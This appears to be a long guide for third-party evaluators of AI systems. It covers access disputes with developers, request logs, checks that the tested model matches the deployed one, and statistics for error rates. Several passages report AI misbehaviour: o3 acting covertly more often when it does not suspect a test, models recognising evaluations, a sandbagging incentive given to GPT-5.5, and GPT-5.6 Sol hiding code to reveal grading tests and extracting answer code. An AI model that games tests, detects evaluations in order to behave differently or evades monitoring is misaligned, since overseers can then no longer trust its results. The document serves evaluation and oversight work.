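Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access at OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an ordinary employee would see colleagues discussing their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because nobody had forced OpenAI to run them, but judged that they did not meet Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September promise.

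OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

OpenAI is right that a first attempt will be limited, but the pledge was for employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to that. No standards are settled, but detailed proposals already existed. Apollo Research had published its own principles in September, warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access or resources.

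By early December, Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of what it considers credible for such work. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching any firm conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

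If Meinke is right, Apollo could offer some evidence on whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but could not establish that models never attempted it during internal deployment. OpenAI's published list of access covered only the first stage of the pilot, which may partly explain the disagreement. Other evaluators can make such disputes less likely by writing the scope as a list of named models, training runs, systems and dates.

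### Seven questions to settle before work starts

The paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues, most of them affiliated with the research organisation GovAI, covers these choices under seven questions. It focuses on the risks of developers using their own AI internally, but every question except what to examine applies to embedded assessments generally.

| Question | Main options | What the paper recommends |
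|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an internal risk assessor or senior alignment researcher |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
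| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If continuous work isn't feasible, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights |
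| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body if those fail |

A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results, much as it selects which products they assess. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would help, but a developer may need notice to vet people and arrange secure access. Continuous assessment mostly removes the problem, although evaluators who spend years inside a company may grow too close to its staff. The paper suggests having colleagues from outside the embedded team review the findings.

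It also proposes that the developer should grant extra requests by default and refuse only for a specific reason, which it should give the evaluator. Transluce's agreement leaves the decision to OpenAI, but the public learns the outcome. An evaluator should ask for both the default and the right to publish the outcomes of its requests.

### The request log

A request log lists what the evaluator asked for, what the developer granted, what it refused and why, and how each answer affects the conclusion. The evaluator should draft that last entry before the developer answers, when there is less reason to play down the effect of a refusal. The log should also include dates, because access granted four days before the deadline may be of little use. If the developer hasn't answered by an agreed date, the evaluator should enter "no answer" and treat the access as refused.

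For the invented assistant, the log might look like this, with the dates left out:

| Asked for | Granted | Refused, with the reason given | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish this log | Yes | Nothing | Readers can see every refusal |
| Test accounts for the chat app and API | Yes, with the usual safeguards on | Nothing | Supports error rates of 1% for chat and 4.5% for the API |
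| Each part's share of tasks, with the usage records behind it | The four percentages | Usage records: customer privacy | The weights in the overall error rate are the developer's unchecked figures |
| Test accounts for business agents | Nothing | All access: customer contracts | No error rate for 20% of tasks |
| Business agents in an empty account filled with invented company files | Nothing | All access: no staff free to set it up | Same gap, but customer contracts no longer explain it |
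| The developer's own test results for business agents | Confirmation that results exist | The results: still preliminary | The developer has seen evidence that the evaluator hasn't, so the evaluator can't assume that the agents resemble the API |
| Access to internal use, and any test results for it | Nothing | Access: unreleased research. No answer about results | No error rate for 10% of tasks, and no way to tell whether the developer already has one |
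| Interviews with two engineers who run the business agents | One interview, with an engineer the developer chose | The other interview: no reason given. The developer must confirm anything the evaluator publishes from the first | Useful for planning tests, but not evidence of a low error rate |

Asking for an empty account tests the developer's explanation. Customer contracts are a poor reason to forbid a test on invented files, so the developer had to give a different reason the second time. A staff shortage is believable just before a release, but the evaluator can now report that business agents went untested partly because the developer would not spare anyone to set up an account. Readers will weigh that differently from a legal obstacle.

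A short list of refusals may only mean that the evaluator asked for little. Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill may stop making requests they expect the developer to refuse, and their logs will then look better than those of evaluators who keep asking. To guard against this, the evaluator can start the log from its ranked list of gaps and record, for each important gap, either a request or the reason for not making one.

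## Check that the tested system is the one in use

Even if a developer grants every request in the log, the evaluator may test something that customers never use. The tested system may be a different version of the model, or the same version with different settings or safeguards. The developer may change the system during the test, or the system may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Most of these differences don't require bad faith, so an evaluator can check for them without accusing anyone.

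### Another version

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta said in its launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer.

Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the tuned version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. After LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

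Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it announced new policies. The label was accurate, but many people who saw the score would have taken it for the score of the model they could download. (Developers could also try out many variants on LMArena in private, which is a separate problem.)

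Outsiders could measure the gap because they could run the downloadable model themselves. When a model stays on the developer's servers, they can often identify it only by its name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that developers routinely change the system behind a name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name didn't change, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still held.

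An evaluator can't treat a dated model name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13", as proof of a fixed system, even though dated names are meant to identify one. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026 and collected 11,600 responses for each. Every response included a code that, according to OpenAI, identified the configuration behind it. The name whose codes varied least was a dated one, yet it returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of its responses. This doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed, since a new code might reflect different hardware, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the codes mean.

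The evaluator can ask for a cryptographic hash of the tested model, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The developer can then state in writing whether the released model has the same hash. An outsider can't check that statement without access to the files, but if it proved false, the developer would find it hard to explain away.

### Comparing two samples of outputs

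An evaluator can also look for a difference from outside. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of text from a reference, meaning a copy the evaluator trusts, with a sample from the service in question. Because language models choose their words partly at random, two answers from the same model usually differ. The test therefore checks whether answers from different samples differ more than answers from the same sample.

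1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for a continuation.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each source, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Average those counts within each pile and between the piles, and calculate:

   difference = average within the reference pile + average within the service's pile − 2 × average between the piles

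5. Find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. One way is to shuffle the two piles together, deal them out again at random and repeat the calculation many times.

Suppose two answers from the reference match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also match at 12, and one answer from each matches at only 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the two sources were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. If only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles produce a difference of 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation.

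Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had quantised some, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, and had planted a hidden statistical watermark in the text of others. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then examined 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the models Meta had published. Some endpoints differed from the published model as much as a different model would have.

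The test doesn't show why two systems differ or whether the difference matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the size of the difference and the gap in accuracy on a programming test. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) cautions that outputs alone can't establish whether a change is a harmless engineering decision or a breach of what the company advertised. An evaluator who finds a difference should ask the developer about it and rerun the most important tests on the system customers use.

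Nobody outside the developer has a trusted copy of a closed model, but the evaluator can use its own test account as the reference. For the invented assistant, the evaluator could compare API answers from the test account with answers from an ordinary account it has paid for. If it tests before release, it can save a few hundred answers and compare them with the released system's.

### What output comparisons miss

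Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to fool such tests. Software they trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's was right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model who made it worked poorly once they had given it a hidden instruction to call itself Llama. The comparison developed by Gao and colleagues did better, but it also fell to chance if a provider sent only one request in five to a quantised copy. Word probabilities gave a stronger signal, but the auditor needs its own copy of the model to compare them with, and the provider can stop supplying the probabilities.

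Newer methods are better at catching a wholesale swap. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model will often repeat one answer to such a question, sometimes a wrong one, that other models don't give. In experiments with 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could have saved a dishonest reseller money or trouble, and raised no false alarm in 16 honest cases. In simulations, it usually caught resellers that diverted only 15% of requests. Of the 28 real endpoints they checked, 7 didn't match the advertised model.

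An evaluator who buys access through a reseller may not be testing the model the reseller advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 academic papers that had used unofficial services claiming to pass requests on to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested from three of these services, 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical benchmark through Google's own service, but about 37% through the unofficial ones. An evaluator should therefore buy ordinary access directly from the developer or through a channel the developer documents.

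Most of this research assumes that the auditor has a trustworthy reference and suspects someone other than its source. When the auditor doubts the developer, there may be no such reference. If the developer gave the test account and the ordinary account the same special treatment, the answers from the two accounts would match.

Secure hardware could close some of this gap. Some chips can run a model in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying the model and software. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% when a small model handled many requests at once. The developer still has to install such a system and let outsiders verify the statements. Ristea and Mavroudis add that these statements give no protection against a company that controls the whole verification process.

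### Other settings or safeguards

The settings that belong in a test report, such as tools, safeguards and reasoning time, may differ between the evaluator's accounts and ordinary ones. Even the randomness setting matters. Cai and colleagues point out that if a provider doesn't disclose it, an auditor can't tell whether a disappointing score comes from that setting or from a substituted model.

Developers often have good reasons to treat evaluators' accounts differently. They may raise usage limits, or turn off a system that would ban an account for sending dangerous requests. Customers don't all get the same system either, because companies try out changes on some users first and adapt their products to local law. A missing filter makes the assistant look more dangerous than it is in use, and extra reasoning time might make it look more reliable.

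The simplest check is for the developer to fill in a table of settings, with one column for the test accounts and one for ordinary customers, and explain any differences. The evaluator then opens ordinary accounts under names the developer won't recognise and runs some of the same tasks on them. The access agreement should permit this, since the developer's terms of use may forbid undeclared testing.

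Comparing the text of answers from test and ordinary accounts uses much more of the information in them than counting errors does. Error counts alone can miss a real difference between the accounts. Suppose the assistant's true API error rate is 4.5% on test accounts and 7% on ordinary ones. With 400 tasks on each, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. To compare safeguards, the evaluator can send both accounts the same requests that a filter should block.

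### A change during the test

In 2020, Meta worked with outside academics on a large set of studies of Facebook, Instagram and the US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the usual feed, which Meta's algorithm arranges. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Users with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which suggested that the algorithm reduced users' exposure to it.

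But Meta had changed the algorithm during those three months. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. Using separate Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% while the measures may have been in force. Much of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have been temporary. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that this period didn't match the experiment exactly and that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently.

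Random assignment made the two groups of users comparable, so the difference between the feeds was real for that autumn, but it couldn't make that autumn's algorithm resemble the ordinary one. The algorithm also changed during the experiment. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the measures from a leaked memo that Jackson helped write for a congressional committee. One of them pushed down posts containing certain keywords about voter fraud, and Meta switched it off on 30 November, with more than three weeks of the experiment left.

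Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The original researchers replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm then in use, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might have given different results. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial about the problem. But in a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, he said that no correction was warranted.

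Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the whole project as its independent rapporteur, told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. For an evaluator, this is in some ways more worrying than concealment, because dozens of careful people can know that a system has changed and still not account for it.

Wagner described Meta's 2020 US election research project as "independence by permission". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside researchers had full independence and that the company didn't pay them. In an interview with Hendrix, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), Wagner agreed that the academics controlled the design and interpretation and did trustworthy work. But Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data and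 could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, academics believed that Meta had refused them data on who follows whom. They learned that the company could have supplied some of it only after *Science* had accepted their paper. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding.

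An evaluator should ask for a dated log of every change to the model, prompts, filters and routing during the test, including emergency changes. It can also run the same small batch of prompts every day and compare the answers with the first day's. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts on which even tiny changes to a model sharply alter its answers, then monitors only those prompts. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest black-box method. However, a developer can easily spot repeated prompts, so daily checks are better at catching ordinary updates than deliberate concealment.

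The order of the tests matters too. If the evaluator of the invented assistant tested chat in the first week and the API in the second, a change to the system over the weekend could explain part of the gap between 1% and 4.5%. Mixing the two kinds of task every day avoids this. If the system changes, the evaluator should report the results before and after the change separately.

### A system that recognises the test

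In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

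Language models can recognise tests even when nobody has designed them to. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When researchers deleted the passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into other reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that suspecting a test made o3 less likely to act covertly.

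A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo reports that Anthropic's researchers found signs of recognition in Claude Mythos Preview's writing at a rate of 0.8%, but in its internal signals at 6.5%. With another method, which translates internal signals into ordinary language, they found signs of recognition 16% of the time in a model that had never mentioned a test.

Even a very good score can be hard to interpret. Apollo let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. OpenAI reports that the model still answered almost every question correctly, but that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the versions without the incentive. The result is reassuring about how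 GPT-5.5 behaves when it suspects a test, but less informative about how it would behave otherwise.

If a system never mistakes real use for a test, a simple formula shows how much recognition could distort a result:

measured rate = share of tests recognised × rate when recognised + share not recognised × rate in ordinary use

If the invented assistant recognised half of the API tests and made no serious errors in those, a measured serious error rate of 4.5% would mean a rate of 9% in ordinary use. That is an extreme case, since recognising a test doesn't help a model that doesn't know the answer. The problem is more serious for behaviour that a model can easily change, such as deceiving a user or interfering with a monitor.

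With black-box access, the evaluator can write each task in two forms, one obviously artificial and one full of realistic detail, and check whether the system behaves better in the artificial one. A difference suggests that the system is reacting to the test. If there is no difference, the system may have recognised both forms as tests or neither. Access to the system's written reasoning helps, but the experiment with o3 also required permission to edit that reasoning. Detecting recognition that the system doesn't write down requires access to the model's internals.

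Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute jointly argue that outside evaluators should have the same tools as the developer's own evaluators, including any tool for suppressing the signals linked to recognising a test. They also say evaluators must assume that test recognition is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That goes further than their own figures support, since recognition is often rare in them, but they are right that an evaluator with black-box access usually can't tell how much it matters. White-box tests that suppress these signals have a weakness too, because the altered model is no longer quite the system that customers use.

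*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes protecting trade secrets by running the model on secure hardware that would let evaluators examine internal signals without seeing the model's raw numbers. According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the part evaluators would use.

### Questions the developer knows in advance

A developer that knows the evaluator's questions can store them and send every request on the list to a careful, expensive model, and all other requests to a cheap one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion, and it works even if neither model can recognise a test. The assistant would pass perfectly, but the evaluator would learn nothing about the answers other users get, even by asking more questions from the same list.

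*Active Fairness Auditing* (Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang, 2022) examines when an audit can rule this out. In its setting, a company uses a model to make decisions about people, and an auditor queries the model to find out whether it favours one group. The paper calls an audit manipulation-proof if all the models the company might be using that give the same answers to the auditor's queries are also nearly equally unfair. The company then can't switch to a much less fair model without changing some of those answers.

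This works if the model has to be simple. If an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone whose income is above some cutoff, a few well-chosen questions will locate the cutoff, and every other decision follows from it. But a model that can fit any pattern of answers can treat the people in the audit fairly and everyone else unfairly. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Augustin Godinot and colleagues proved that for such flexible models, no strategy for choosing the questions does better than choosing them at random. Large language models are very flexible, so an evaluator can't expect a well-chosen set of questions to reveal the rest of their behaviour.

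It helps if the auditor knows something the company doesn't. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Jade Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who already knows the right answers for some cases. A company that alters its decisions to look fair will get some of those cases wrong, and it has to make more errors to hide more unfairness. The auditor has to keep the cases private, because a company can easily prepare for a public dataset.

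The evaluator of the invented assistant should therefore draw tasks at random from a large private collection, write new ones for each round, and send some of them from ordinary accounts at irregular times. Ristea and Mavroudis also suggest varying locations and patterns of use so that the tests blend in with customers' requests. A developer that logs the tests can still prepare for the next round, which is one reason the UK institute asks developers not to log its tests. The evaluator can publish its questions once it has finished with them so that readers can check the marking, but it will then need new ones for the next version.

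## Test the accessible part and say how much the results show

Selecting tasks at random makes it harder for a developer to prepare for a test. It also lets the evaluator calculate how far the result could be off by chance. That calculation applies only to the collection of tasks the evaluator drew from, so it matters who assembles the collection and how.

### Draw the tests at random and fix the analysis first

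The evaluator should draw test cases at random, because nobody can tell how representative they are if the developer supplies them or the evaluator picks the ones that look interesting. It should draw them separately within each row of the coverage table so that small rows get enough tests. For example, it could give the API as many tests as chat, then weight each row's error rate by its share of use.

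The best source of test prompts is a record of real requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI by sampling ChatGPT conversations at random, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having a newer model write the next answer. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those answers to forecast the rate after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly were right in 7 of 13.

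Even this sample left out business customers, API traffic and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. Outside evaluators rarely get such records, but public data can partly replace them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from the company's own recent traffic. The developer of the invented assistant refused to share usage records, so the evaluator would have to combine public conversations with its own tasks and say so in the report.

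Before running any tests, the evaluator should write down how many to run, how to mark them, how to treat crashed or unclear ones, and how to calculate the results. If 5 of the 18 serious API errors were debatable, an evaluator who decided not to count them after seeing the total would cut the error rate from 4.5% to 3.25%, perhaps without noticing any bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of government bodies, recommends approving the experiments and a draft report before connecting to the model.

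Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses, including that their forecasts would beat the naive assumption that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The results for GPT-5.4 didn't support that hypothesis. Their worst forecast, of how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was 21 times too low. They froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes used to score them, although they had updated their method after the model's release. Because the hypotheses were on record, readers can see the failure alongside the successes.

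### Error rates and their intervals

The results for the invented assistant look like this:

| Part tested | Tests | Serious errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| API | 400 | 18 | 4.5% | 2.7% to 7.0% |
| Both together | 1,400 | 28 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 2.9% |

The intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also applies to language models. For chat, the lower limit is the true error rate at which 10 or more errors in 1,000 tests would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would. If evaluators used this method on many random samples, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

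The chat and API intervals don't overlap, so the difference in error rates is unlikely to be due to chance. Halving the width of either interval would take about four times as many tests. With 1,600 API tests and the same error rate, the API interval would run from about 3.5% to 5.6%.

These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for grading mistakes or differences between the test tasks and real use. The combined figure still covers only 70% of the assistant's tasks.

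### What zero failures show

Now suppose the evaluator had run 300 independent tests and found no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

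p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the assistant makes no serious errors in 300 tests, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its serious error rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 serious errors in a million uses. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the assistant would have a 97% chance of passing all 300 tests but would still make about 100 serious errors per million uses. The evaluator would need about three million tests without a serious error to bring the limit down to one per million.

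The bound also assumes that the evaluator would recognise any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects before being reassured that they found none. If the marking software misses half of all serious errors, 300 apparently clean tests are compatible with a serious-error rate of up to 2%.

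Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that a model's rate of harmful answers is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The same result reduces the odds that the rate is one in 1,000 rather than one in 2,000 by less than a quarter. A modest test can therefore provide much less evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

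For rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence of which kind is being tested, even if its success rate is high. Evaluators seldom know these success rates, but they could estimate them by trying the campaign on models with known weaknesses.

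### Repeated and similar prompts

The figure of 3 ÷ n counts independent tests, and ten rewordings of one request aren't independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, which implies:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + ρ × (B − 1))

B is the number of tests in each group of similar tests. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if results within a group are always identical. If the 300 clean tests were 30 requests, each worded ten ways, with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 55 independent tests, and the upper limit on the error rate would rise from 1% to about 5.5%.

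Correlated questions can make a real test set much less informative than its size suggests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and questions that share a rule have an average correlation of about 0.9. The whole benchmark therefore carries roughly as much information as 130 independent questions. Correcting for the correlation widens the margin of error around a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the three leading models.

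Asking an automated marker to judge the same answer again adds little information. In experiments on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth fewer than two independent ratings (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025).

Repeating a request helps show how often it leads to a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. An evaluator who collects one answer per request could easily record most of those requests as safe.

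### Capability scores as lower bounds

If a model genuinely solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, it can do at least that much. The 60 failures may reflect the evaluator's time, tools and prompts rather than the model's limits. The 95% interval, from about 30% to 50%, shows how much the score might vary on similar tasks with the same set-up. A better-equipped user could get the model to score well above 50%.

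The report should therefore give the time or token budget and the number of attempts as well as the set-up, and say whether performance was still rising when testing stopped. According to the International Network's guide, evaluators should also record the settings they tried and discarded. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the set-up and keeping the rest for the final score. With 100 tasks, that leaves only 20 to 30 for scoring, so better elicitation means a wider interval around the score.

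Measuring the hypothetical assistant's error rate calls for a different approach because the rate is meant to describe ordinary use. Expertly tuned prompts could make the assistant look more reliable than its customers would find it.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

A capability score is a lower bound only if the successes are real. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but could not determine how many of the model's successes were real. OpenAI had given METR much more than an ordinary customer gets. METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness. OpenAI also answered questions about risk and shared information about internal incidents.

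METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

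The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at finding loopholes. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. A standard rule stopped METR from choosing the most convenient number, but publishing all three was more informative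 because readers could see how much the result depended on the rule.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so part of the evidence came from the developer. More access to the model would not have fixed the tasks. METR thought that the prompts and the wording of the instructions could also affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators could vary both in a retest.

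METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and concealment, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that are equally obvious, but weaker for a model that hides them well. METR acknowledged that a better-behaved successor might have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional test before release could not rule this out.

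OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Counting failures doesn't work when they are so rare that the tests will probably produce none. OpenAI says its simulation of ChatGPT use can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses near misses as well as failures.

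For each request in a test set, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour in response to that request. A request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%. The method then looks only at the riskiest requests:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as the request gets riskier.
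2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the scale of the deployment.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by a quarter of its remaining size with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

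Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with complete answers also gave accurate forecasts.

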